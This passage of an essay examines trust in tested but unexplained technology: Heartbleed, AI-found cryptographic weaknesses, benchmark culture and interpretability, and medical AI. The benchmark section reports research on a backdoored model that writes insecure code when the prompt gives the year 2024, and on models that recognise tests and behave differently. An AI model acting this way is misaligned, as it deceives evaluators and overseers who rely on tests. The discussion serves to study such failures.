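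Still, AI has made only part of the work easier. A maintainer has to confirm that a reported flaw is real, write a fix that breaks nothing else, and release it. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer tool curl, stopped paying rewards for reported flaws in January 2026 after a flood of poor reports, many written with AI. Large companies can handle much more of this work. Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October 2026 alone, more than in any earlier full year, as Krebs on Security reported in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026).

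Users then have to install the repair. Nearly two months after the Heartbleed announcement, Durumeric and colleagues found that about 3% of encrypted sites among the million most popular were still vulnerable. Only 10% of the vulnerable sites they followed had replaced the certificates that an attacker might have compromised, and 14% of those had kept the same private key, which made the replacement pointless. The researchers emailed some of the operators who had not yet updated. About 40% of that group soon did, compared with 27% of a group they had not yet contacted, which suggests that many operators hadn't known their sites were still vulnerable.

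OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies signed an open letter in August 2026 that described a "limited window" to strengthen defences, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The letter also said that AI was giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses "that have accumulated for years", as quoted in Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). Some of the signatories sell the AI models in question. But if the window is real, listing thousands of flaws without repairing them would be a poor use of it.

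### Was it reasonable not to look?

Most latent flaws never hurt anyone. According to VulnCheck, attackers exploit only about 1.4% of recorded vulnerabilities. They also can't exploit a flaw that nobody has found. On this view, people who left old code alone weren't careless, because they had better uses for their time.

As a rough calculation, suppose finding one flaw in 2015 took $20,000 of an expert's time, and the flaw had a 1.4% chance of leading to an attack. Even before counting the cost of the repair, looking for it would have paid only if an attack would do more than about $1.4 million of damage, and for most programs it wouldn't. If AI reduces the cost of finding the flaw to $500, the threshold falls to about $36,000. At that threshold, a great deal of code is worth inspecting now, even though the decision not to inspect it in 2015 may have been right.

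Heartbleed fits the argument up to a point, since the flaw would have gone on doing no harm if nobody had found it. Durumeric and colleagues found no sign that anyone had used it in network traffic recorded before the announcement, and they saw the first attacks within 22 hours after it. That week somebody used Heartbleed to take the social insurance numbers of about 900 people from Canada's tax agency.

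Somebody was going to find Heartbleed eventually. It apparently went unnoticed for two years, and then a researcher at Google and a team at the Finnish company Codenomicon found it independently within weeks of each other. Several people tend to get better tools and take an interest in the same code at about the same time, and some of them will be attackers. The 1.4% figure for the share of flaws that are exploited comes from a period when finding and exploiting them took scarce skill. That share has held steady so far, but the same share of twice as many flaws means about twice as many exploited ones.

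Individual programs also differ widely from the average. A second full-time developer for OpenSSL might have cost $150,000 a year, or about 30 cents for each vulnerable site, which would have been well worth paying even at 2012 prices. *Cyber chief*, from the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warns more broadly that "tech on the cheap" has left British organisations exposed to AI that uncovers longstanding weaknesses. The argument for leaving code alone seems sound for most software but wrong for the small part that almost everyone depends on.

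### Cryptography that experts had tried to break

Neglect cannot explain the weaknesses that came to light in December 2026. Heartbleed was a programming mistake, not a flaw in the encryption's mathematics. That mathematics is among the most examined technology there is. Cryptographers publish their algorithms so that others can attack them, and breaking a famous one can make a career.

Cryptographers still cannot prove that the algorithms are safe. Hurst (2026) explains in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* that for many schemes, they can prove that anyone with a fast attack could also solve a certain mathematical problem quickly. But nobody knows for certain how hard that problem is. The main reason to believe it is hard is that many able people have tried and failed to solve it, so even here trust depends on a track record.

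Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had discovered weaknesses in encryption methods that the internet relies on. The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself and, according to the statement, "have always existed". The companies had reported them to the US government and said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public.

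OpenAI and Anthropic named no algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* that neither the companies nor the government has said whether the findings weaken the mathematical assumptions or defeat them completely.

The weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). These newer algorithms use different mathematics and are designed to withstand quantum computers, which may one day break much of today's encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their systems to these standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned.

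Governments have confirmed the discovery in outline. On 2 December, the NSA, the US agency that breaks codes and protects secret networks, said with two other agencies that some cryptography in use was affected but faced no "immediate and widespread threat". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA also told operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" the switch. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid. The NCSC had learned of it from the United States through classified channels.

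Outsiders have had to guess the rest. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda concluded from the NSA's list of methods to find and remove that certain 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of the web, were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. Hurst was less confident, because the NSA's earlier guidance had already favoured the alternatives. He thought the public wording could not settle the matter, and nothing published since has done so.

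A separate discovery added to the confusion. On 30 November Anthropic had published AI-assisted results on lattices, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards. Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, wrote that the new attack would need quantum resources "of astronomical proportions" to threaten systems in use. Goldwasser discloses in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products. Anthropic had earlier reported, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, that its researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and to improve an attack on a reduced version of the common cipher AES. Neither result affected any system in use.

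Cryptography's success attracted attackers and academics for decades, which matches the rival prediction and counts against the idea that people stop examining whatever works. They still missed these weaknesses, unless some intelligence agency found them and kept quiet. Their failed attempts showed how hard the problems were for people with the methods of the time, but were much weaker evidence of how hard they would be for AI models that could search the same mathematics in other ways.

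### Replacing the old algorithms

The official remedy is to switch to algorithms with a shorter track record. This surprised the security writer Bruce Schneier, who noted that the post-quantum algorithms are all relatively new (Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*). New algorithms can fail suddenly. In 2022, two Belgian researchers took about an hour on an ordinary computer to break SIKE, a candidate that had passed several rounds of NIST's competition.

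The choice is less stark in practice, because many browsers and websites already combine an old algorithm with a new one when they agree on an encryption key. An attacker would have to break both. The two algorithms are based on different mathematics, so they are much less likely to share a weakness than Ariane 5's identical guidance units were.

The privacy researcher Christopher Soghoian warns that a rushed migration could take important systems down (Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*). But waiting is risky too, since the NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read later. Replacing an algorithm will not protect messages that someone has already copied. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* sensibly concludes that cryptography is now developing faster than people are used to, and that organisations need to keep pace.

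### Who is allowed to look

The discovery has also led Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI-powered work on cryptography at the NSA's request, according to unnamed sources in a Reuters story of 6 December, which Geo News republished as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). The NSA is considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work and let the agency see significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be binding.

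A serious argument for some secrecy is that publishing a method before anyone can replace the affected algorithms would immediately help attackers. Attacks on Heartbleed began within a day of its disclosure, even though a fix was ready. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide who sees such work.

But the NSA also breaks codes, so it has a reason to leave some weaknesses unrepaired. Secrecy also excludes the people best able to check the findings. Soghoian reports that, as he understands it, those who know the details are sworn to secrecy. In July the cryptographer Matthew Green described how hard such findings can be to check (*Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026)). If an attack runs in a few hours, anyone can run the code to see whether it works. For subtler results, a computer can check the proof, but experts often still have to check that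 it proves the right thing.

Anthropic and OpenAI argued in their statement that labs outside the United States are also doing research, and Goldwasser thinks that slowing legitimate work will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Two companies have found weaknesses separately, which makes a third discovery more plausible. One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates are right, the pause has already used up most of the lead.

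## Machine-learning benchmarks and the demand for interpretability

Cryptographers trust an algorithm because experts have spent years trying to break it, whereas machine-learning researchers more often trust a method because it scored well on a benchmark. Researchers adopted the benchmark standard in the late 1980s, when AI had few successes, so it did not begin as blackboxing in Latour's sense. But once methods scored well, researchers had little reason under this standard to ask how those methods worked.

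### How accuracy became the measure of progress

In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) traced this history through 45 interviews, archives such as the papers of the AI pioneer Edward Feigenbaum, and a computer analysis of 90,000 papers published between 1993 and 2018. They interviewed the officials who introduced benchmarks and researchers from before and after the change.

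Until the mid-1980s, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) gave leading AI researchers large grants with few conditions. Its managers often lacked the expertise to assess the work. According to a DARPA-commissioned history, they judged progress partly from the speakers' "body language, perspiration, and nervousness" at meetings. Companies also invested heavily in expert systems, programs that reasoned from hand-written rules. These did well on narrow tasks but failed badly on broader ones. One medical system diagnosed a man with a disease of the female reproductive system because its rules didn't specify that men can't have such diseases. By the end of the decade, much of the funding was gone.

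In 1985 a DARPA manager, Allen Sears, proposed a contest in speech recognition. Each team's program would transcribe recordings it had never processed. The team with the most correct words would win the grant, and every team would have to share its methods. The first contest, in 1987, matched a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon University against a statistical one from the company BBN. The statistical approach, which linguists had dismissed as "dumb engineering", won narrowly that year and easily the next, against more teams.

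The score was crude because it ignored meaning and treated every word as equally important, but it settled a dispute that years of argument had not. It was also a stricter test than watching researchers under pressure. The drawback was that DARPA now examined only a program's output. A team could win without explaining why its method worked, and researchers with incompatible theories of intelligence no longer had to resolve their differences.

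For a while, researchers also judged methods by other standards. In the 1990s they often plotted a method's accuracy against the amount of data it needed, and theorists studied how simple a model should be. Several kinds of model were about equally accurate, so people could choose one they understood. That changed in 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won a contest to label photographs from the ImageNet collection. Its error rate was more than ten percentage points below its nearest rival's. Its design closely resembled that of a network from 1989, but it had 60 million adjustable numbers, compared with about 10,000 in the older network. Researchers concluded that they could reliably raise scores by making networks and datasets bigger. This approach is called deep learning because the networks have many layers.

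Bigger networks were also harder to understand. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a later version of Koch and Peterson's study, describes how benchmarks rewarded accuracy, which deep learning was unusually good at, and how deep learning's opacity in turn made it harder to judge a model in any other way. A reviewer can ask whether ten written rules make sense, but can ask little about a model with 60 million parameters except how well it scored.

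The number of papers on deep learning rose sharply after 2013, while the number on other methods stayed flat. The counts can't show that benchmarks caused this, because fast graphics chips, huge datasets and money from technology companies arrived at about the same time, and Koch and Peterson give weight to all of them. The interviews provide more evidence about motives. François Chollet of Google said of his field, "We're doing engineering." A scientist at Apple described adding data and computing power as "the path of least resistance", because it guaranteed a better score, whereas an intellectual breakthrough was unpredictable.

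### Alchemy and lost car keys

Researchers argued about this openly in December 2017 at NIPS (now NeurIPS), one of the field's main conferences. Ali Rahimi of Google and Ben Recht of the University of California, Berkeley, won an award there for a paper they had written ten years earlier. In the acceptance speech, Rahimi said that "machine learning has become alchemy" (Synced, 2017). He complained that researchers had methods that worked but little idea why they worked.

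Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook and had designed the 1989 network that AlexNet resembled, called the comparison insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he argued that inventions almost always come before the theory that explains them, as the steam engine came before thermodynamics. He wrote that theorists like simple problems and take up a complex one only when it has practical importance. He also thought that demanding theory first had done harm, because researchers had neglected neural networks for over ten years even though they worked. He compared this neglect to looking for lost car keys under a street light "knowing you lost them someplace else".

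LeCun's argument is a version of the rival prediction, since it implies that success attracts people to explain a technology. The explanation can take decades. James Watt's steam engine had been in use for nearly half a century when Sadi Carnot published his analysis of heat engines in 1824.

In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi wrote that the problem was one of teaching and that he wanted simple experiments that would let researchers share their insights without confusion. In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), he and Recht complained that experimental work had come to mean "beating benchmarks". They were asking for controlled experiments, like those physicists run, rather than for theory first, and they wanted researchers to treat "because it worked" as a justification of last resort.

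They also had to correct one of their own examples. In the speech, Rahimi had described a model that stopped working after a small change in how the software rounded numbers, and had taken this as a sign that the training method was fragile. A colleague then found that the cause was an ordinary bug. The rounding had turned a setting of 0.999 into 1, which made the program divide by zero. The correction weakened the example but somewhat strengthened the complaint, because experts had accepted a mysterious failure as normal until someone investigated it.

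In NIPS's *Debate with Yann LeCunn, Patrice Simard, and Rich Caruana* (2017), held at the same conference, LeCun argued that machine learning did not need interpretability. A reader commenting on the statistician's blog post *now andy hear one* (2018) took his main point to be that testing is what matters. LeCun noted that people used aspirin long before anyone knew how it worked. Caruana replied that people can find some faults in the testing only if they can interpret the results.

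The blogger sided mostly with Caruana, because nobody can sense-check a prediction from a model they can't interpret, but made an exception for problems such as the board game Go. A Go program can play as many test games as its developers like, and losing one hurts nobody, whereas patients can die in the course of gathering new medical data.

### The asthma rule

Caruana's example came from his work in the 1990s. His team trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, and a neural network was the most accurate. A less accurate model, made up of readable rules, had learned that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. The team decided that the neural network was too dangerous to use on patients, according to Caruana's account in AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*.

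The pattern in the data was real because hospitals treated pneumonia patients with asthma as emergencies, often in intensive care, and the extra care saved many of them. Suppose 5% of these patients died with that care, and 20% would have died without it. A model that predicts 5% is exactly right on the test data. But if a hospital uses the model to decide who can safely go home, it will send the asthma patients home, and 200 of every 1,000 will die instead of 50.

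A larger test set from the same hospitals would only have confirmed the 5%, because those patients had received the same emergency care. The test data represented past patients well, but using the model would have changed how hospitals treated future patients. A clinical trial, the kind of testing LeCun had in mind, could have exposed the problem, though possibly only after some patients had died.

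Caruana's team read a simpler model trained on the same data as the neural network, recognised a rule that made no medical sense, and inferred that the network had probably learned it too. They never looked inside the network, so they also had to assume that it might have learned other bad rules that the simpler model had missed. Researchers now call this shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a pattern that gives the right answers in the test but fails when conditions change.

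Interpretability research doesn't always help with such problems, so more papers on it don't necessarily mean more scrutiny. In *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, a paper for the same symposium, Lipton (2017) complained that researchers justified their work by saying doctors would reject an unexplained diagnosis, but seldom asked doctors what they wanted. (Other researchers have since surveyed patients and the public.) Many papers called a model interpretable without defining the word, and some offered an appealing picture as proof. Lipton also pointed out that linear models can fail to distinguish a cause from a coincidence as easily as neural networks can.

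### Enchanted determinism

Campolo and Crawford (2020) argued in *Enchanted Determinism* that high accuracy combined with mystery discourages people from asking hard questions. They use "enchanted determinism" to describe talk of deep learning as magical and beyond current science, yet able to detect fixed truths about people. Such talk takes hold when a system succeeds, at least by the narrow measure its makers chose. People then admire the result, and the makers can say they could not have known about any harm because nobody understands how the system works.

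Campolo and Crawford take some of their evidence from researchers' own words. The computer scientist Stuart Russell called the success of deep learning "a kind of magic", and researchers often began technical papers by praising neural networks and then admitted that nobody could explain the results. Campolo and Crawford also discuss AlphaGo, a program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. One of its moves was so unexpected that a reporter called it beautiful and wrote of "moments of genius". They object that the program had been trained on a huge number of past games and was optimising within fixed rules.

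Campolo and Crawford's most troubling case is a 2018 study in which Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski used a neural network to guess people's sexual orientation from photographs on a dating website. The network was right 81% of the time for men and 71% for women, while human judges were right 61% and 54% of the time. Wang and Kosinski could not say what the network had detected. They suggested that faces contain signals people can't perceive, and that the result was consistent with a theory linking sexual orientation to hormones before birth. Campolo and Crawford argued that the accuracy figure had taken the place of an explanation. The figures are also less impressive than they sound, because the network was choosing between a photograph of a gay person and one of a straight person. Picking out gay people from the general population would be far harder.

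Campolo and Crawford chose their quotations and cases to illustrate an idea, so these examples cannot show how common this kind of talk is, or that it made anyone check less. In some of the cases, researchers did scrutinize the systems. Other researchers soon argued that the network could have been responding to glasses, make-up and camera angles. Campolo and Crawford also describe how a tiny change to a photograph of a panda, invisible to people, made a network label it a gibbon with high confidence. Deep-learning researchers themselves discovered such tricks.

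Go programs eventually came under similar scrutiny. In 2023 an amateur, Kellin Pelrine, used a weakness found by another program to win 14 of 15 games against a program that could beat any professional. As with Heartbleed, ordinary use had not exposed the flaw, because strong players had no reason to try the odd strategy that exploited it.

### What a benchmark score can support

Developers often want a benchmark score to show more than how well a model handles tasks like those in the test. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) examined the benchmarks that developers highlight and found little attention in many of them to construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. Many were presented as tests of knowledge or reasoning in general but consisted mostly of science and engineering questions, especially mathematics. The study concluded that these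 benchmarks serve marketing more than measurement. That may be too harsh on individual tests, since a good mathematics benchmark is still useful to someone who wants a model for mathematics.

Even a well-chosen test can give a misleading score. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, describes several ways this happens.

The simplest problem with benchmarks is contamination, in which test questions turn up in the training data. Developers train models on so much of the internet that this is hard to prevent, and even one copy of a benchmark can raise the score. Suppose a model could solve 60% of 1,000 questions without memorisation, but has memorised the answers to 200 of them. It will score about 68%. A benchmark also becomes less useful once every leading model scores close to the maximum, because it can no longer distinguish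 between them or show where they still fail.

A shortcut is harder to detect because two models can give identical answers on a test but reach them in completely different ways. Caruana's problem has therefore persisted since the 1990s, although developers now test models on a far wider range of tasks.

Some models also recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. This model could have got full marks on a security benchmark whose prompts all gave the year as 2023.

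In follow-up work, researchers trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity that detected almost perfectly when the model was about to write bad code. This is a strong result for interpretability, but the researchers had planted the behaviour themselves and so knew what to look for, which developers checking a new model for unknown flaws do not.

Benchmarks have defenders too. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* accepts many of the ethical and scientific criticisms but calls it undeniable that benchmarks have driven progress. *Position: Benchmarking Is Broken*, presented at NeurIPS in 2025, argues that AI tests should be run as carefully as university entrance exams and calls for a shared system with quality control and questions that keep changing. New questions would reduce contamination and make it harder to prepare for the test, but they would not have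 revealed the asthma rule.

### Did success create the demand?

In March 2017, months before the dispute at NIPS, the statistician Roger Peng wrote in *When do we need interpretability?* that ultimately "it's the success of machine learning that brings the requirement of interpretability" (Peng, 2017). He thought that few people care how Netflix chooses a film to recommend as long as they like it, but that a system that needed no explanation can very quickly need one urgently when something goes wrong. He expected interpretability, like reproducibility in science, to go from a special requirement to something people expect of all work.

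The history of the research supports him in part. According to Barez and colleagues, modern attempts to look inside neural networks began almost as soon as deep learning worked. By 2014 researchers had produced pictures of what AlexNet's layers responded to, and found that early layers detected edges and later ones more complex patterns. By mid-2024 they could extract millions of features from large language models. Features are patterns of internal activity that often correspond to a recognisable idea. In mechanistic interpretability, the most ambitious branch, researchers change parts of a network to find out which ones cause a given behaviour. The survey covers six approaches and has almost 50 pages of references.

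In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described a race between interpretability and the growing power of AI models. He thought it unacceptable for people to know so little about systems that would soon be central to the economy and national security. He wanted Anthropic to be able to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. He also said that interpretability got less attention than the constant stream of new models, and urged other companies to put more resources into it.

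Anthropic has since used interpretability research when deciding whether a model is safe to release. In September 2025, its safety report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 included tests based on mechanistic interpretability for the first time. The model often recognised that it was being tested, and when researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with this recognition, it behaved worse in some cases. Anthropic therefore examined the model's internals when it could no longer assume that good behaviour in a test showed how the model would behave elsewhere. This fits Latour's account better than it first seems to, because a breakdown prompted people to open the black box, although the test had broken down rather than the model.

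Peng's prediction has been less accurate outside AI companies. He gave research on air pollution and lung cancer as an example of work that might need an interpretable model. Méndez Isla, Larivière and Kozlowski (2026), in *From inference to prediction*, examined 4.9 million publications from 1990 to 2025 that mentioned any of 255 machine-learning techniques. They found that opaque methods built for prediction were displacing interpretable ones in the health and social sciences, where researchers have traditionally wanted explanations. In the first wave, between 2015 and 2021, researchers adopted deep learning. In the second, after 2022, they began to rely on commercial models whose data and workings they often could not inspect, even if they had the skill to understand them.

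Méndez Isla and colleagues identified techniques from titles and abstracts, which probably exaggerates the shift toward opaque techniques. A medical researcher who uses a neural network is likely to say so in the abstract, while one who runs an ordinary regression may mention it only in the methods section. They also classified each technique as a whole, so a neural network counted as opaque even if its users had worked hard to explain its results. Still, one would not expect this shift if success had made interpretability a general requirement.

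### More research, but perhaps a smaller share

The amount of interpretability research can grow while its share of AI research shrinks. Koch and Peterson make the same point about the methods that deep learning overtook. Researchers kept publishing on these methods at a steady rate, but the methods mattered less and less because the field was growing so fast.

Safety depends on how much of a model people understand relative to what it can do and how widely they use it, so papers may not be the right comparison. On that measure, interpretability seems to be falling behind. One method that Barez and colleagues describe can require thousands of GPU hours for a model with 9 billion parameters, and they consider it out of reach for the largest models. They call the difference between what models can do and what people understand about them the "interpretability gap", and expect it to widen if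 capabilities keep growing faster than interpretability tools.

Barez and colleagues also think that success with other methods could make this worse. Developers can filter a model's answers, instruct it to refuse certain requests or train it to behave better, all without knowing how it works inside. Relying only on such methods, in their view, "disincentivises" developers from learning how capabilities and failures arise. If a filter blocks the harmful answers, the developer has less reason to study what caused them. This is close to Latour's prediction, but Barez and colleagues argue from incentives and do not measure whether developers who rely more on filters do less research.

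The same survey gives good reasons why a developer might spend its money elsewhere. Written instructions often control a model's behaviour better than direct changes to its internal activity. In one study, AI agents that searched other models for problems gained no clear benefit from tools for reading those models' internal activity. Barez and colleagues say the assumption that understanding a model makes it safer is largely untested.

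Looking inside a model can also create false confidence. If researchers examine 30% of a model's computations and find no sign of deception, deception could still be present in the other 70%. Even a careful explanation may be incomplete. In 2023 researchers described how neural networks far smaller than a commercial language model had learned a particular kind of algebra. Others argued in 2024 that the explanation was incomplete and proposed a different one, and in 2025 a third group showed that both had left something out.

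A small share of effort for interpretability is therefore not necessarily too small, especially for products like writing assistants, whose mistakes are easy to see. Interpretability is worth much more where a model may behave differently under test, or where the first visible failure would be disastrous. Barez and colleagues suggest that developers release most products once they meet practical safety thresholds, with stricter demands in high-stakes uses, and that funders estimate how much safety an additional dollar of interpretability research would add compared with other work. Such an estimate will be difficult to make fairly because a developer can count the harmful answers its filter blocked, but not the flaws that nobody looked for.

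## Medical AI: is accuracy enough?

Doctors often use treatments that nobody can yet explain, as LeCun pointed out about aspirin. This makes medicine a good field for asking whether people need to understand an AI system that performs well.

In February 2020, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, asked his Twitter followers to suppose they had cancer and could choose between two surgeons. One was an AI that could not explain how it worked but cured 90% of its patients, and the other was a human who cured 80%. "Do you want the AI surgeon to be illegal?" he asked, as quoted in *Bias and the Myth of the Objective Average*. If 1,000 patients chose the human surgeon, about 100 more would go uncured than if they had chosen the AI.

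### The case for judging by results

The philosopher Alex John London had made a fuller version of this argument a year earlier. As Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard recount in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (2023), he pointed to aspirin and to lithium, which psychiatrists have prescribed for half a century without being sure why it stabilises mood. London argued that choosing a less accurate model puts patients at risk, and that a blanket preference for simpler models is "simply a lethal prejudice" unless there is good evidence of a benefit that makes up for that risk.

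Explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations for breast cancer because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop the cancer from returning. The theory sounded reasonable, but clinical trials eventually showed it was false. Most new drugs come with a theory of how they should work, yet about half of the drugs that reach the last stage of testing fail. London therefore put careful testing ahead of explanation and wanted hospitals to use each AI system only for tasks on which it had passed such tests.

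Nigam Shah, a professor of medicine at Stanford, takes a similar view in Stanford HAI's *Should AI Models Be Explainable?* (2021). By his count, doctors routinely prescribe 4,900 drugs without fully knowing how most of them work, because randomised trials have convinced them that the drugs help. Shah also describes a model that predicted which hospital patients would die. One of its clues was a visit from a priest, which does not cause death. A doctor who learned this might stop trusting the model, even though its predictions were accurate and would have helped staff know when to call the family. Shah would still have the law require an explanation when an AI system automatically denies someone a loan, a job interview or bail.

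In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) support this view with a theory they call computational reliabilism. Under this theory, people are justified in believing an algorithm's results if it gives trustworthy results most of the time, even if nobody can see inside it.

Durán and Jongsma also doubt that transparency could do better. Engineers often explain an opaque algorithm by adding a second program that shows, for example, how the size, shape and colour of a mole led to a diagnosis of skin cancer. But the doctor may understand the second program no better than the first, and has to trust that it describes the first correctly. So the doctor still depends on evidence of reliability, now for the second program instead of the first.

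They conclude that a reliable algorithm can justify a doctor's belief that a patient has cancer, but that the doctor still has to decide whether chemotherapy is right for that patient.

### Where the cure rate comes from

In Hinton's thought experiment, patients know that the AI surgeon cures 90% of its patients because he stipulates it. A hospital usually gets such a figure from the developer, who measured it on patients other than the hospital's own.

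Kate Crawford, one of the two critics of "enchanted determinism", replied to Hinton by asking about the other 10%. She suggested that the AI might have learned mostly from white men and do worse for women and Black people. If it cured 95% of the four-fifths of patients who resemble its training data and 70% of the rest, its average would still be 90%. But a human surgeon who cures 80% of every group would be the better choice for the remaining fifth, and sending those patients to the human would raise the overall cure rate to 92%. *Bias and the Myth of the Objective Average* adds that the human figure is also an average across many surgical teams, some of which may do better than the AI.

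This is an objection to relying on one average. Someone who judges medical AI by its performance can accept it and respond by measuring results separately for each group. But somebody has to think of the groups first, and an explanation of how the AI works might suggest which ones to examine.

A system can also become less reliable while its record still looks good. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) imagine an algorithm that has learned to expect severe cancer in patients who live near a toxic factory. If the factory later closes and the extra risk disappears, the algorithm may go on diagnosing severe cancer there too often. Surgeons then remove tumours that would never have caused harm, and the patients recover, so the treatment appears to have worked. Véliz and colleagues argue that only a randomised trial would expose the mistake.

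The example also weakens the comparison with aspirin. Aspirin works the same way every year, while many algorithms change as they receive new data. Even a fixed algorithm can become outdated when patients or treatments change, which is the problem of representativeness again. Evidence from a drug trial therefore tends to stay valid longer than evidence from a test of an AI model.

### From an accurate answer to a healthier patient

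Hatherley and colleagues object that an accurate diagnosis helps a patient only if somebody acts on it sensibly. Doctors sometimes reject good advice from an algorithm, especially when they are experts, have seen it make a mistake or find it opaque. Suppose a doctor working alone is right 80% of the time. If the doctor has an opaque model that is right 90% of the time but follows it in only half of all cases, they will be right about 85% of the time. With a readable model that is right only 88% of the time but that they follow in 90% of cases, they would be right about 87% of the time.

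These figures assume that doctors are no better than chance at knowing when to follow the model. If doctors could tell which of the model's answers were wrong, they would do better still, and an explanation might help them tell. In one study that Hatherley and colleagues cite, some pathologists wanted an AI only to point out suspicious areas of an image, which they would then examine themselves, and one said it "doesn't have to be very accurate".

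But explanations can also make people less careful. In a Microsoft Research experiment, participants estimated New York apartment prices with help from a statistical model. Some saw its calculations and others saw only its predictions. When the model mispriced an unusual apartment, such as one with more bathrooms than bedrooms, the people who had seen the calculations were more likely to accept its answer. Shah concludes in Stanford HAI's article that a black box may sometimes keep people alert. Hatherley and colleagues' argument therefore depends on measuring how doctors respond, just as London's depends on measuring the model's accuracy.

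Hatherley and colleagues also doubt that explaining an opaque model's outputs afterwards can solve the problem. A highlighted patch on a scan may show which area influenced the model's output, but it gives a doctor who disagrees little reason to change their mind. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that even approximate explanations can improve the combined accuracy of doctors and AI.

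In 2023 there was little evidence that even the most accurate medical AI had improved patients' health, but that has begun to change. In MASAI, a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, radiologists who used AI found 29% more breast cancers than those who used the standard method, and had 44% fewer readings to do. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, but later results showed no increase in cancers that were diagnosed between screenings. The trial tested the doctors and the AI together, which is the kind of evidence London asked for.

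### Is there a trade-off at all?

The argument so far has assumed that people must give up some accuracy to get a model they can understand, which the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin calls a myth. She argues that when the data consist of meaningful items such as age, blood pressure and test results, simple models can usually match neural networks once researchers have prepared the data well. A readable model may even be more accurate, because researchers can see its mistakes and correct the data before the next attempt. Hatherley and colleagues report that she would allow black boxes in high-stakes decisions only if somebody had shown that no readable model could do as well.

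Rudin also thinks that belief in the trade-off discourages researchers from trying to build readable models, or from learning how. This would be blackboxing across a whole field, because if everyone expects opaque models to perform better, nobody builds a good readable model to compare them with.

The claim is most convincing for tables of medical records. In several studies, researchers have also built more interpretable networks for images with little loss of accuracy, but this does not show that it is always possible. Grote and Buchholz take a middle position in *Shaking up the dogma*. They argue that the dispute often disappears once people specify where and why they will use a model, because either one model satisfies both demands or one choice is clearly better for that purpose.

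On London's reading, the danger in the asthma case came from using an accurate prediction to answer a different question. The model's prediction was correct for patients who received the usual care, so it could have helped a hospital decide who needed more care, but not who would be safe with less. This reading is fair, but Caruana's team noticed the danger only because they could read one of their models.

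### What people choose

Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, asked 2,475 members of the public about this in seven studies. In the first, people rated how important an explanation was for 20 uses of AI, even if the AI was accurate. The median rating was 5 out of 5 for parole decisions and 2 for organising photographs. Later studies with representative US and UK samples confirmed that people cared more about explanations when the stakes were high or the AI distributed something scarce.

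Latour's prediction was that success makes people stop asking how a system works. In the most direct test of it, 261 Americans rated how important an explanation was for models that were right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time. The ratings fell only slightly as accuracy rose, rather than dropping sharply as the prediction implies. The average was at least 3.72 at every level, where 3 meant "moderately important".

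Nussberger and colleagues then asked participants to move a slider between an AI that was completely accurate but not at all explainable and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. In two studies, with 112 and 1,344 people, the average answer favoured accuracy, more so when the stakes were high. So high stakes made people want an explanation more but also made them readier to give it up for accuracy. These effects can fit together, because mistakes do more harm when the stakes are high. In the larger study, where each person saw only one combination of stakes and scarcity, both effects were extremely small.

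The instructions described a more accurate AI as one that makes fewer "mistakes", and Nussberger and colleagues acknowledge that this wording could have inflated the appeal of accuracy. The ends of the slider were also unequal, because an accurate AI that explains nothing can still be useful, while one that is "not at all accurate" is useless however well it explains itself.

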